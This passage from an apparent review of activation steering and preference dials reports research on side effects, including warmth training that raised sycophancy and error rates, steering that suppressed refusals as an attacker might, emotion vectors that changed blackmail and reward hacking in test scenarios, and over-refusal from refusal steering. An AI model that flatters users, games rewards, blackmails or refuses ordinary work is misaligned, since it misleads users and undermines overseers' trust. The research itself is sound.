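A vector can also cause side effects because it contains more than the behaviour it is named after. The difference of means includes everything that differs on average between the two sets of examples. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) lists topic, writing style and length as common contaminants, and notes that some imbalance can remain even after researchers balance the examples.

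The problem is easy to see in image generators. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (2026) describes an age dial built from descriptions such as "a young woman" and "an old man". Turning it changed the person's gender as well as their age. The remedy in that case was to balance the descriptions.

A contaminated vector can appear to work well. In *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, Yuan and Vlachos (2026) gave a small Llama model pairs of statements and asked whether one followed from the other or contradicted it. The model always answered "entailment", meaning that it followed, even for the claim that if Alice is married to Bob, then Alice is married to Alice. The researchers built a vector from the difference between successful and failed answers and applied it only to the kinds of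 question the model got wrong. Accuracy on these rose from zero to 100%.

Applying the vector to questions that the model already answered well cut accuracy from 99.6% to 40.4%. The vector mostly made the model say "contradiction" rather than reason better, because successful answers to the questions it used to fail had almost always been "contradiction". Someone who tested the vector only on those questions would have concluded that it improved reasoning.

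Ong and colleagues' paired prompts guard against differences in topic, but they can't separate behaviours that the request itself joins. For example, a prompt that asks for thoroughness almost inevitably asks for a longer answer too. A vector's effect on length is strongly related to its position on the main axis. We would expect this if many of the vectors contained some "write more", but also if the model itself tied these behaviours together.

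The remaining explanation is that the model may use the same internal features for several behaviours. A network can represent more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap, which is called superposition. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) shows mathematically how this overlap disturbs an attempt to change one feature, and in a small numerical example, less overlap led to cleaner changes. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* provides indirect evidence from real models. Forcing the personality vectors to be perpendicular made them much weaker, which the paper explains by suggesting that some traits share structures the model needs to write coherently. The weaker steering could also have other causes.

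These explanations are compatible. Training text that pairs two behaviours could lead a model to use shared features for both, and a vector built from that model would then capture both. Some behaviours may also be linked by meaning. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* suggests sentiment and toxicity as an example, because toxic text is usually negative.

The causes call for different repairs. Better-balanced examples can fix an impure vector but won't remove a link that the model has learned. One way to tell the causes apart is to request the same behaviour in words, without steering. If the side effect still appears, the vector can't be its only cause. Cho and colleagues found that the word "concise" made replies seem less expert without any steering, which suggests a learned link between concision and seeming less expert.

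Developers may be able to remove a learned link with further training. Hahm and colleagues trained their models to avoid the unwanted behaviours before fine-tuning them on the harmless ones, and the unwanted behaviours never appeared. They had to know in advance which behaviours to train against.

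## Effects on refusals, truthfulness and bias

A dial can change behaviours that protect users or other people, such as refusing to help with a crime, correcting a false belief about a medicine, or declining to judge a stranger by a stereotype. Someone who asks for a warmer tone isn't asking for less protection. Warmth is a useful test case because it sounds harmless and ChatGPT has a dial for it.

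### Training a model to be warmer

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five models (Llama 8B and 70B, Mistral Small, Qwen 32B and GPT-4o) to write more warmly. They took 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT, told GPT-4o to rewrite each reply in a warmer style without changing its meaning or facts, and trained the five models on the rewritten replies.

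The warm versions gave wrong answers more often than the originals on all four tests. Errors rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on questions that invite common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on general knowledge. The originals had error rates between 4% and 35%, and the average increase was 7.4 points. The increase given in the paper's abstract, 10 to 30 points, is well above this average for plain questions.

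The warm models' disadvantage grew to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad, and people who are upset may be especially likely to want a warmer model. The disadvantage was 11 points in tests of sycophancy, where the user suggested a wrong answer, such as London for the capital of France.

Ibrahim and colleagues checked other explanations. Warm replies were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average increase only to 7.0 points. Scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics hardly changed, except that Llama 8B lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. Running only those tests on the larger models would not have revealed the problem.

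The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. But *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* and *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (Cheung and Yang, 2026) report that harmless steering and warmth training can weaken refusals in some models. Both papers also report ways to reduce the damage.

In the most important check, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations, but with replies in a cold style that was direct and emotionally neutral. Error rates were between 3 points higher and 13 points lower than those of the original models. This suggests that the warm style reduced accuracy, rather than training on these conversations in itself. The researchers acknowledge that the warm and cold replies may also have differed in other ways.

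### Whether warmth or retraining causes the errors

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues dispute this explanation in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026). They trained three models on 15,870 conversations from the same source, and one version of the data kept the original replies. If warmth were the problem, training on the original replies should have lowered accuracy less than training on the warm ones. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points.

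| Test | Llama 3.1 8B, unchanged | Llama 3.1 8B, warm | Qwen3 8B, unchanged | Qwen3 8B, warm | DeepSeek-R1, unchanged | DeepSeek-R1, warm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misconceptions | −9 | −9 | −9 | −6 | −3 | −2 |
| General knowledge | −2 | −6 | −5 | −9 | −14 | −5 |
| Medical questions | −2 | −3 | −3 | −4 | −10 | −9 |

The warm replies did more damage in four of the nine comparisons, less in four, and the same in one. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues attribute most of the loss to a mismatch between the training data, which consisted of long, casual conversations, and the tests, which consisted of single, precise questions. When they trained Llama on 4,803 warm examples that resembled the tests, its scores on misconceptions and general knowledge did not drop.

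Their own results still don't rule out an effect of warmth. One test checks whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise states as true. Llama's honesty score fell by 23 points after training on the 4,803 warm examples, compared with 8 points when the tone of each example suited its task. The other two models also did worse with uniform warmth. The comparison doesn't isolate tone, because the examples with a suitable tone included firm replies to users who were seeking agreement.

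Both teams may be partly right. The reply used about ten times as many conversations, and two of its three models had only 8 billion parameters. Ibrahim and colleagues ran their cold check on larger models, and their only 8-billion-parameter model was the one that lost general knowledge. Small models may get worse after almost any retraining, while larger ones get worse more specifically from being trained to be warm. Training the same models on warm, cold and unchanged replies would help settle this.

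### Asking for warmth in a prompt

These experiments changed the models' parameters, so they don't show what a product's warmth setting does. ChatGPT's warmth setting probably adds written instructions instead, so tests of prompts are more similar to how it works.

Ibrahim and colleagues found that using a system prompt to make models warmer reduced accuracy less, and less consistently, than training them to be warmer. The largest drops, 14 points for Qwen 32B and 12 for Llama 70B, occurred when the user had stated a wrong belief.

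Shi, Mehreen and colleagues wrote four prompts that ran from minimal to extreme warmth, the closest either paper comes to testing an adjustable setting. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on school mathematics fell with each increase in warmth, from 91.5% to 84.6%. They also tried the warmth instructions from the earlier experiment, which cut GPT-4o-mini's score for general knowledge from 73% to 62%. The same instructions raised Llama 8B's score for mathematics from 39% to 65% but halved its score for medical reasoning. The team suggests that the detailed prompt happened to help Llama reason through the mathematics.

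More careful wording avoids much of the loss in accuracy. When a prompt asked GPT-4o-mini to be warm only if the user's message was emotional, the model's mathematics score was within about a point of its score with the minimal-warmth prompt, and its general knowledge score was its best with any prompt.

*FIGS* (2026) tested four models with a prompt that asked for both warmth and honesty. All four became less sycophantic, and none became worse at acknowledging what users had disclosed about themselves. A purely factual prompt reduced sycophancy by another 5 to 18 points but often made the models fail to acknowledge the user. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, those failures rose by 41 points. *FIGS* tuned the combined prompt on the same test it used for scoring, so the prompt may work less well elsewhere.

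### Steering one safety behaviour and testing the others

Ong and colleagues' matrix of side effects covered mostly style and conversation. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, measured side effects among behaviours that matter for safety. They used Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, and 18 sets of test questions in nine areas:

- refusal of harmful requests
- stereotyped guesses about people
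- agreement with toxic statements about social groups
- answers that contradict a supplied text
- invented facts
- social behaviour, such as sycophancy and needlessly prolonging a conversation
- reasoning
- honesty, including resistance to common misconceptions
- moral and political judgement

The team steered the first five and measured all nine. They tried to improve the model on bias and hallucination (contradicting a text or inventing facts), and to suppress its refusals, as an attacker might.

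The study compared five steering methods. CAA adds a difference of means to the activations, while PCA and LAT add a main direction of variation. DIM and ACE also use a difference of means, but reduce the activations along that direction instead of adding a vector.

Two scores describe each result. Effectiveness is the share of the possible improvement that steering achieved. If a model avoids bias on 80% of questions and steering raises this to 85%, it has gained 5 of a possible 20 points, so effectiveness is 0.25. The other score is:

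entanglement = √(average of the squared changes on all tests outside the target)

Suppose the scores on three other tests change by +0.02, −0.10 and +0.04. Entanglement is then √((0.0004 + 0.01 + 0.0016) / 3) ≈ 0.063. Squaring gives large changes extra weight and removes their sign, so an accidental improvement counts as much as an accidental loss of the same size. A high score means that the dial disturbs other behaviour a lot, but it doesn't necessarily mean that the model became less safe.

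Dividing effectiveness by entanglement gives about 4 in this example. The table shows the highest and lowest ratios for each target. A negative ratio means steering moved the target in the wrong direction.

| Target | Best combination | Ratio | Worst combination | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer refusals | ACE, Qwen | 9.68 | LAT, Gemma | −0.73 |
| Less hallucination | PCA, Llama | 1.76 | ACE, Gemma | −0.96 |
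| Less bias | LAT, Qwen | 8.37 | CAA, Gemma | −0.41 |

ACE had both the best and the worst ratio of effect to side effects in the comparison, so a developer can't pick a safe method by reputation. A high ratio can also come from a small effect with even smaller side effects. Steering against bias always achieved less than 20% of the possible improvement, perhaps because the models already scored well.

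Social behaviour and moral and political judgement changed most, whichever target the team chose. Entanglement for these areas exceeded 10% in Llama and was about 5% in the other two models, while entanglement for reasoning stayed below 2%. In the worst case, a score for social behaviour fell by 76%. As with warmth training, a developer who tested only reasoning would have missed the main side effects.

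Some side effects differed in direction between models. Steering models away from contradicting a supplied text moved Gemma's political answers to the left and Llama's to the right. Across the experiments on hallucination, the largest shifts were 28 points to the left and 25 to the right. The conference page for *SteeringSafety* gives smaller shifts, of 19 and 21 points, but in both versions a user who steered a model to stick to its sources could also change its political answers.

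PCA also had beneficial side effects in Llama, reducing hallucination and improving some social behaviour. Suppressing refusals lowered scores on a test of everyday morality by up to 26%, but it had negligible effects on morality and toxic statements in Qwen.

The strength of the steering also mattered. Siu and colleagues normally discarded any setting that changed a model's replies to ordinary requests too much. Without this filter, steering against refusals and hallucination worked better, but entanglement often more than doubled. Steering only when a prompt resembled the intended cases recovered much of the loss. This worked badly for bias, because the test questions were too similar to ordinary requests for the software to distinguish them.

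The team didn't test steering towards more refusals because earlier work had found that it makes models refuse everything. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes a milder version of this problem in Phi-3 Mini, a small model from Microsoft. Steering it towards refusal made it turn down more safe requests and lowered its scores for factual recall and reasoning. It never refused a question on those tests, so excessive refusal can't explain the lower scores. A user who asked such a model for more caution could get less accurate answers.

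All of these models are small, with at most 8 billion parameters. Siu and colleagues found similar patterns in two even smaller versions of Qwen, but those results are weak evidence about commercial models many times larger.

### Dials for social bias

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) reports mixed results from an early test on a large commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet. Researchers turned 29 features up and down, using strengths from −20 to 20. A feature is a direction in the model's activations that software finds automatically and labels according to the text that activates it. The model's score on a general knowledge test changed relatively little at strengths between −5 and 5 but dropped sharply outside that range. The researchers then looked for side effects within the usable range.

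Raising the strength of a feature labelled "Gender bias awareness" from −5 to 5 increased the model's gender bias score by 10% and its age bias score by 13%. The label described the texts in which the feature was active, and the researchers warn that this needn't match the feature's effect on the model's answers. A user who turned up a dial with that label, probably expecting a fairer model, could therefore get a more biased one. Similarly, a feature for anti-abortion views increased anti-immigration answers by about 22%, while a feature about immigration increased them by only 4%.

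Two other features reduced bias, much as users would expect from their labels. Turning up "Multiple perspectives and balance" from 0 to 5 reduced age bias by 17% and disability bias by 7%, with no loss of accuracy on the bias test. A feature for neutrality and impartiality lowered bias scores in all nine categories, though it may have slightly reduced accuracy. *Shifting Perspectives* (2025) trained a separate steering vector to reduce each of eight kinds of social bias.

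Whether a shift counts as a side effect can depend on where the model starts. Turning up a feature for political neutrality raised the share of anti-abortion answers from 32% to 50%. Anthropic treats 50% as neutral on this issue, so the feature made the model more neutral, as its label suggested, though a user who saw only the direction of change might have thought it made the model more conservative. In a small additional test, prompts had off-target effects comparable to those of features, so using prompts instead may not avoid side effects.

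A dial can improve a model's bias score without reducing stereotyping. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* (Raedler, Li and colleagues, International Conference on Machine Learning workshop, 2025) tested steering against stereotypes. The steering suppressed stereotyped outputs, as intended, in models that had only had their initial training, but in fine-tuned models it mostly suppressed unrelated outputs.

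A summary score that ignores irrelevant completions can make a model look less biased even when it produces stereotypes just as often. Suppose a model completes sentences about people with a stereotype 45% of the time, the opposite of the stereotype 35% of the time, and something irrelevant 20% of the time. If steering cuts irrelevant completions to 5% and raises the opposite of the stereotype to 50%, the stereotyped share of relevant completions falls from 56% to 47%, although the model still produces a stereotype 45% of the time.

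Most models that people talk to have had further training of this kind, so the result matters for products. Raedler and colleagues hypothesise that fine-tuning squeezes activations into fewer directions, which would leave unrelated behaviours closer together and harder to steer separately. If they are right, developers also can't rely on steering tests run before fine-tuning.

### Character traits, emotions and conduct

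The links also extend beyond tone to conduct such as cheating and deceit. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes directions for character traits in Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, mainly "evil", sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. In its experiments, training models only on flawed answers to mathematics problems strengthened all three traits.

They then tried to undo the damage in two ways. Subtracting the vector for an unwanted trait while the finished model was writing reduced the trait but could also lower the model's score on a general knowledge test. Adding the vector during training worked better, because it already supplied the shift that the flawed data would otherwise have taught, so training built less of that shift into the model's parameters. The researchers removed the vector afterwards, and the model kept its better character with little or no loss of knowledge.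 A user's dial acts on a finished model, so it resembles the first method and could have the same side effect.

Work by Sofroniew and colleagues on Claude Sonnet 4.5 suggests that similar links exist in a much larger model. They had the model write short stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions, from calm to desperate. They got one vector per emotion by averaging the activations for that emotion and subtracting the average across all emotions. These vectors represent what the model has learned about emotions but don't show that it feels anything.

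To see whether the vectors affected the model's choices, the researchers asked it which of two activities it would prefer, for every pairing of 64 activities. They converted the answers into Elo scores, which are used to rank chess players. They then steered the model only at the words that described half of the activities. The "blissful" vector raised those activities' scores by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, if the model had chosen one activity over another half the time, it would now choose it about 77% of the time with "blissful" and 15% with "hostile".

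Sofroniew and colleagues report that emotion vectors also changed how often the model engaged in sycophancy, blackmail in test scenarios, and reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored instead of doing the task. If a developer built a dial for a cheerful or calm manner from such vectors, turning it could therefore change how honestly the model does its work.

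## Settings beyond the trained range

Researchers who measure side effects usually choose settings at which the model still writes normally. A user who keeps asking for more can reach settings that the dial's training data didn't cover.

The limits of the trained range depend on the kind of dial. A dial with target scores, like Guan and colleagues' softness dial, is outside its range when the target is higher or lower than every clip's score in the collection. A dial with reward weights is outside its range at any weighting that training never sampled, such as a safety weight of 0.02 when training used only weights from 0.1 to 0.9. A steering vector has no list of trained settings, but its strength can be measured in multiples of the average difference between activations with and without the behaviour, from which it is built. Adding that difference once to activations without the behaviour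 moves them roughly to where activations with it normally lie, while adding it five times moves them far past that point.

Training may also cover each setting separately but not the combination a user chooses. Five attributes with ten levels each allow 100,000 combinations, so a few hundred clips could include every level of every attribute and still miss almost all combinations. A setting covered in training may also fail in a new situation, such as when the user writes in a language that the examples did not include.

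Outside its trained range, a dial can stop responding, so that another "more" changes nothing. It can also reverse, so that "more" reduces the attribute. Or the attribute can keep rising while the rest gets worse, until the output is useless. The same dial can behave differently at different settings.

### How repeated commands leave the range

Suppose caution runs from 0 to 1, a system starts at 0.5, and each "more cautious" adds 0.15. The first three commands give 0.65, 0.80 and 0.95. The fourth would give 1.10, which is above the maximum. The user typed the same words each time and gets no indication that the last command exceeded the range.

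Whether repeated "more" commands push a setting beyond its trained range depends on how the software turns each command into a number. Binary search can't overshoot because its steps keep shrinking. But if each command raises the setting by 25%, the steps grow as the setting approaches the limit. With a starting value of 0.5 and a limit of 1, the fourth command takes the setting from 0.98 to 1.22.

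If turning a dial up starts to have the opposite effect past some point, users may respond by turning it up further. Suppose caution peaks at a setting of 1.0 and falls beyond it. At 1.10, the user gets a less cautious answer than before and asks for more caution. That moves the setting to 1.25, where the answer is even less cautious. Asking for less caution would help, but the user has no reason to try it. The experiments below vary the setting automatically, so they show where dials reverse but not how often users would keep raising the setting past that point.

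### Where steering peaks and where text breaks down

In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) steered 13 models, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, as the models summarised conversations, news articles and scientific papers. They tried strengths from −5 to 5, where a strength of 1 adds the average difference between the two sets of examples once. The table shows average scores for a small Llama model on news articles. Lower readability scores mean simpler text.

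| Strength | Focus on topic | Sentiment | Readability | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.02 | −0.55 | 6.69 | 0.00 |
| −1 | 0.10 | −0.30 | 6.52 | 0.00 |
| 0 | 0.14 | −0.08 | 6.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 4.94 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.79 | 5.40 | 0.10 |

Sentiment rose by a fairly steady 0.22 to 0.28 per step up to a strength of 1, then by 0.59 in the next step. That jump would have surprised a user used to the earlier steps. Readability improved up to 1 and then declined, though the scores varied so much between summaries that this could be chance. The toxicity setting had no effect until a strength of 2, when the text was already deteriorating. Braun and colleagues think safety training limited its effect.

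Beyond a strength of 2 in either direction, text quality fell substantially in all the models. They first invented facts that suited the attribute, such as happy events that were not in the article. At higher strengths, they repeated words associated with the attribute. By a strength of 5, the text was so poor that even the topic score fell. A fluent summary with an invented event could easily mislead a reader, while repetition is easy to spot. Larger models stayed coherent and accurate at strengths where smaller ones did not.

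Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, found a similar reversal when they steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours at strengths from 1 to 20. An LLM judge's score for the behaviour usually rose, peaked at a low or moderate strength and then fell. Coherence and relevance to the question fell steadily, approaching zero at high strengths. A few behaviours, mostly formatting, benefited from stronger steering. The paper is inconsistent about which of the others steer well. When strength was varied, personality traits reached lower peak scores than personas such as pirates, but in the comparison with prompting, personality traits scored 90.8 out of 100 and personas 67.1.

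The usable range also depended on the amount of data. For a vegan persona, vectors built from more examples kept working at higher strengths. But a developer can't determine the limit from the vector itself, because the size of the difference between the two sets of examples had almost no correlation (−0.05) with how well steering worked.

*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) steered 16 layers at once in a larger and newer model, Qwen3.5-27B, whose answers quickly became incoherent as the steering strength increased. All 313 answers passed a coherence test at a strength of 1, but only 63 passed at 3 and four at 5. The misalignment score was low both at weak strengths, where the text was intact, and at strong ones, where it had collapsed, so anyone who looked only at that score could have concluded that the incoherent model was safe.

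Collapsed text can also look like successful steering. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your LLM, Your Style*, gave seven models choices such as arranging spice jars alphabetically or leaving them jumbled, and steered the models towards either option. Suppose a model leaves the jars jumbled half the time, and a strong push towards tidiness makes 90% of its replies unreadable. It can then choose the jumbled option in at most 10% of replies, so steering seems to have shifted the choice by at least 40 points, even though the model has mostly stopped answering.

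The team therefore accepted only ranges in which fewer than 1% of replies were unreadable and at most 5% of replies at either end were repetitive. A reply counted as repetitive if it had 30 words or more and fewer than a quarter of them were distinct. Steering still worked well within these limits. Across 20 behaviours, the models chose the target option 21% of the time without steering, 83% with a positive push and 10% with a negative one.

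The raw strengths at the ends of these ranges differed about fiftyfold between models. In natural units, they were much closer, at 1.4 to 2.8 average differences in the negative direction and 2.1 to 4.1 in the positive. This is broadly consistent with the limit of about 2 in the summarisation experiment. But Liu, Liu and colleagues chose the settings that gave the widest control, not the points at which each model failed. For Qwen2.5-32B, those were also the most extreme settings they tried, so its limit may be higher.

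Steering too strongly can also make answers much longer. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that strong steering towards compassion lengthened one method's answers from about 360 tokens to about 1,000, while two other methods kept answers no longer than the baseline's.

### Why a large push breaks the text

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, analysed a simplified language model in which steering changes the probability of each possible next word as follows:

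new probability = old probability × exp(α × M) / Z

Here α is the steering strength, and M measures how much more likely the word is in examples with the attribute than in examples without it. Z makes the probabilities sum to one. The formula has the same form as the optimum for reward weights.

Suppose a joy dial acts on a choice between three words. "Ecstatic" has an M of 2, "happy" has 1 and "table" has 0.

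| Strength | "ecstatic" | "happy" | "table" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 9% | 90% |
| 1 | 6% | 20% | 74% |
| 2 | 26% | 32% | 43% |
| 3 | 60% | 27% | 13% |
| 5 | 94% | 6% | 0.4% |

As the steering strength increases, the combined probability of "happy" and "ecstatic" rises along an S-shaped curve from 10% to almost 100%. The probability of "happy" alone peaks and then declines because "ecstatic" replaces it. At a strength of 5, the model would write "ecstatic" almost every time, even where the sentence needed "table". This would explain the repeated words in the summaries.

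Taimeskhanov and colleagues checked the predictions on eleven real models. As steering got stronger, most of the words they tracked rose in probability and then fell, while a few kept rising. The share of answers that expressed the attribute mostly followed an S-shaped curve. In some cases, a punctuation mark became the most likely next token, and the text degenerated. That may be why Bas and Novak's judge detected less of a behaviour at high strengths, although the formula predicts that the attribute as a whole will keep rising.

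The theory also predicts that, at strengths near zero, the damage to the model's predictions of ordinary text grows with the square of the strength, so doubling the strength from 0.1 to 0.2 would quadruple the damage. The first few commands therefore do little damage, and a user who expects the same of later ones will underestimate the damage they do.

At very large strengths, the output no longer depends on the prompt, so the damage levels off. Layers rescale activations to a standard size before using them, so a large addition along the steering vector shrinks everything else. Suppose the activations are (3, 4), where the first number is the part along the steering vector and the second is everything else, including the user's question. Their length is 5, so rescaling them to length 1 gives (0.6, 0.8). Adding 3 along the vector gives (6, 4), which rescales to (0.83, 0.55). Adding 30 gives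 (33, 4), which rescales to (0.99, 0.12). Steering did not change the 4, but the question now has little influence on what the model writes.

Adding a vector changes both the direction and length of the activations. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, separated these effects in seven models. Direction alone could be used to predict whether a text had an attribute, such as positive sentiment, almost as well as the full activations could, while length alone was little better than guessing. This seems to favour methods that turn the activations towards the attribute while keeping their length fixed.

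Methods that turn the activations while keeping their length fixed can also fail. When Aparin and Gaintseva turned the activations until their cosine similarity with the steering vector was 0.7, keeping the original length made the model much worse at predicting ordinary text. Letting the activations grow 20% longer reduced perplexity, a measure of how poorly the model predicts text, by a factor of about 1.8, while scores for the attribute stayed within about 2.5 percentage points. The researchers suggest that strongly steered activations need the extra length to hold other information, but did not test this explanation.

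A single strength number is hard to interpret because its effect depends on the size of the activations. Adding 3 to the first coordinate of the activations (3, 4) changes their direction considerably, but adding 3 to the first coordinate of (30, 40) hardly changes it. The same setting can therefore be mild for one token and extreme for another.

*Angular Steering* (2025) rotates the activations instead of adding to them, so the dial is a circle with no maximum or minimum. Benchmark scores mostly held up around the circle, but some models did worse in one region. The paper suggests that rotating the activations there also brought in a competing feature. Some settings can therefore make a model perform worse even when the dial has no extremes.

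### SteerScope: 23 methods compared

A better steering method might avoid this damage. To test this, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, built a test suite called SteerScope and compared 23 methods on two small Google models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Nineteen of the methods change activations, two use prompts and two retrain the model. The researchers used each method to try to bring a given concept, from a full set of 500, into the model's answers.

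SteerScope has 15 measures. One scores how clearly the concept appears, from 0 to 2. Eleven cover side effects: relevance to the question, fluency, knowledge, language understanding, mathematics, following instructions, truthfulness, two kinds of social bias, compliance with harmful requests, and refusal of harmless ones. One tests how well steering carries over to other languages, and two test how much it depends on the training examples.

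The team summarised the side effects by dividing each loss by the full length of its scale and averaging the eleven results, counting gains as negative losses. They tried 14 strengths for most of the adjustable methods.

Stronger effects generally came with greater side effects. One of the strongest methods, A-PSR, adjusts its steering for each token. At its best overall setting, it raised the larger model's concept score by 1.30 points but worsened the side-effect measures by an average of 12% of the scale.

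No activation method had a stronger effect than a tailored prompt, a short instruction that another language model had written for the concept, without also having greater side effects. To check whether this result depended on weighting all eleven measures equally, Yang and colleagues tried a million random weightings. In more than 99.8% of them, no activation method was both stronger than the prompt and less damaging. When the weightings concentrated on a few measures, that share fell to 89% for the smaller model and 92% for the larger one. A developer who cares about only one or two side effects might therefore find a method that beats the prompt.

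The result doesn't show that words are better for making graded adjustments. The prompt had only one setting, so the test did not compare "slightly more" in words with a small increase in strength. The task was also unusual, because the prompts told the model to mention the concept even where it was out of place. Results might differ for traits such as caution or warmth, or for larger models.

Prompts involve a similar trade-off. On 50 concepts, the tailored prompt raised the larger model's concept score by 1.08 points and lowered relevance by 0.04 points. A blunter prompt, which required content related to the concept even if it made no sense, raised the concept score by 1.45 points but lowered relevance by 0.51 points.

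Among the activation methods, vectors learned through training generally had milder side effects for the same steering effect than vectors calculated from averages or taken from ready-made features. Weak steering sometimes improved other abilities. In the smaller model, some vectors slightly raised general knowledge scores, and reversing them removed the gain or turned it into a loss. This is consistent with the theory that steering always does some damage, because the theory concerns average prediction across all text, and scores on a single test can still improve.

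Yang and colleagues then kept each method's setting fixed and gave the models prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The table shows changes for the smaller model on scales from 0 to 2. The English score is before the arrow, and the average for the other languages is after it. HyperSteer and FLAS use an extra network that takes a written description of the concept as input.

| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
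|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored prompt | 0.96 → 1.03 | 0.11 → 0.20 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 → 1.34 | 0.48 → 0.58 | 0.07 → 0.05 |
| HyperSteer | 0.79 → 0.80 | 0.34 → 0.72 | 0.16 → 0.45 |
| Difference of means | 0.31 → 0.31 | 0.27 → 0.61 | 0.26 → 0.58 |
| FLAS | 1.06 → 0.47 | 0.67 → 0.57 | 0.15 → 0.28 |

Most methods kept their effect in the new languages, but their side effects grew. Of the 13 methods that worked well enough in English to compare, 11 lost more relevance in the other languages than in English, and nine lost more fluency. With the difference-of-means method, both losses more than doubled while the concept score stayed the same. A developer who tested only the steering effect in Korean would have missed these larger losses.

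The choice of training examples could also determine whether steering helped at all. With only 24 examples per concept, the difference of means raised the smaller model's combined score for concept, relevance and fluency by 0.03, less than the typical variation of 0.04 between five different sets of examples.

### Rewards and returns outside the data

Reward-based dials have a different problem outside their trained range. Training adjusts a reward model until it ranks the examples correctly, but doesn't directly constrain its scores elsewhere. Suppose the examples cover caution from 0 to 1. One reward model's scores might keep rising with more caution, while another's might rise until 1 and then fall. Both rank every example the same way, so there is no way to tell from the examples which is right, yet at a setting of 1.1 they would push the system in opposite directions.

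Guan and colleagues took every training target from an existing clip. If the highest softness score among those clips was 8, their reward model was never trained to pick the better of two clips for a target of 12. The softer clip would be the sensible choice, but the training did not require the model to choose it.

However, their stuck dials are evidence only about the edge of the trained range, and the tests of the risk dial α stayed inside it, so neither experiment shows what happens beyond that range.

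More direct evidence comes from return-conditioned agents, which take a target for total reward as an input. Developers train these agents to imitate recordings in which each action is labelled with its return, the total reward collected from that point on. To run an agent, they set a target return, and software subtracts each reward from the target as the agent earns it.

According to *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (2026), developers generally set the initial request above the highest return the task allows, to encourage the agent to do well. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that training does not constrain how an agent responds to a request far above anything in its data.

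Requests beyond the trained range sometimes work. *Decision Transformer* (2021), an early paper on these agents, tested a wide range of requested returns and found that they correlated highly with the achieved returns on every task. In some Atari games, such as Seaquest, requests above the best return in the training data could also succeed. The paper concludes only that the agent can sometimes extrapolate. Because a return measures success at a task, this is weak evidence about attributes such as caution or softness.

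Other requests fail even in very simple tasks. *Free from Bellman Completeness* (2023) gives an example with two steps, in which one action always earns 0 and the other always earns 1. One recording earns 0 and then 1, and the other earns 1 and then 0, so both have a return of 1. The best plan is to earn 1 twice. The recordings contain every action this plan needs, but neither recording follows it. In the paper's proof, an agent asked for a return of 2 acts as if it were asked for 1. The recordings with that return begin with either action equally often, so the agent picks its first action at random.

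*Adjusting the Output of Decision Transformer with Action Gradient* (2025) found, in a simple experiment, that the agent had little ability to find better actions than those in its data. *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer* (2024) addresses a related problem, in which the requested return loses influence over the agent's decisions. A user's "more" or "less" command then has less effect, even when the request is reasonable.

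Developers can prevent out-of-range requests by offering only settings that appear in the training data. *On the Effectiveness of Offline RL for Dialogue Response Generation* (2023) divided returns into a fixed number of bands for a chatbot and always requested the top one. The chatbot never received an unfamiliar setting, but the method requires recordings of good conversations for training.

Even a return that appears in the data can be a bad request if luck affects the outcome. Suppose one action always earns 5, while another earns 10 a fifth of the time and nothing otherwise. Every recording with a return of 10 came from the gamble, so an agent asked for 10 will gamble too and earn 2 on average. The survey describes this as choosing actions for their best outcomes instead of their average ones. A user who asked such an agent for better results would get more reckless behavior and worse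 results on average.

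## Dials on agents that act

A user can ignore a bad reply, but an agent may already have acted by the time the user sees anything. A coding agent, for example, may search files, edit code, run programs and send messages before it reports back.

Small side effects also add up over many steps. If an agent has a 1% chance of making an unwanted change at each step, the chance of at least one over 50 steps is about 40%. If turning a dial raises the chance per step to 2%, the total rises to about 64%. These figures hold only if the steps are independent, but later steps usually build on earlier ones, so one early mistake can spoil the rest.

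Some actions are also hard to undo. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) includes written safety rules that let a coding agent edit files and run tests freely but require it to ask before it deletes files, overwrites shared code or sends messages. The agent may skip asking if the user explicitly requests more autonomy. A user who only wanted fewer interruptions could therefore lose the check before a deletion.

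Users who look only at the finished work may miss side effects along the way. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), people who automatically accepted a coding agent's changes understood the code less well than people who reviewed each file. The setting may not be the cause, since less attentive people may be more likely to choose automatic acceptance.

### What "be more cautious" could mean

A softness dial for a simulated robot changes something that a user can see in a short clip. Caution is harder to pin down. If a user tells a coding agent to be more cautious, the agent could:

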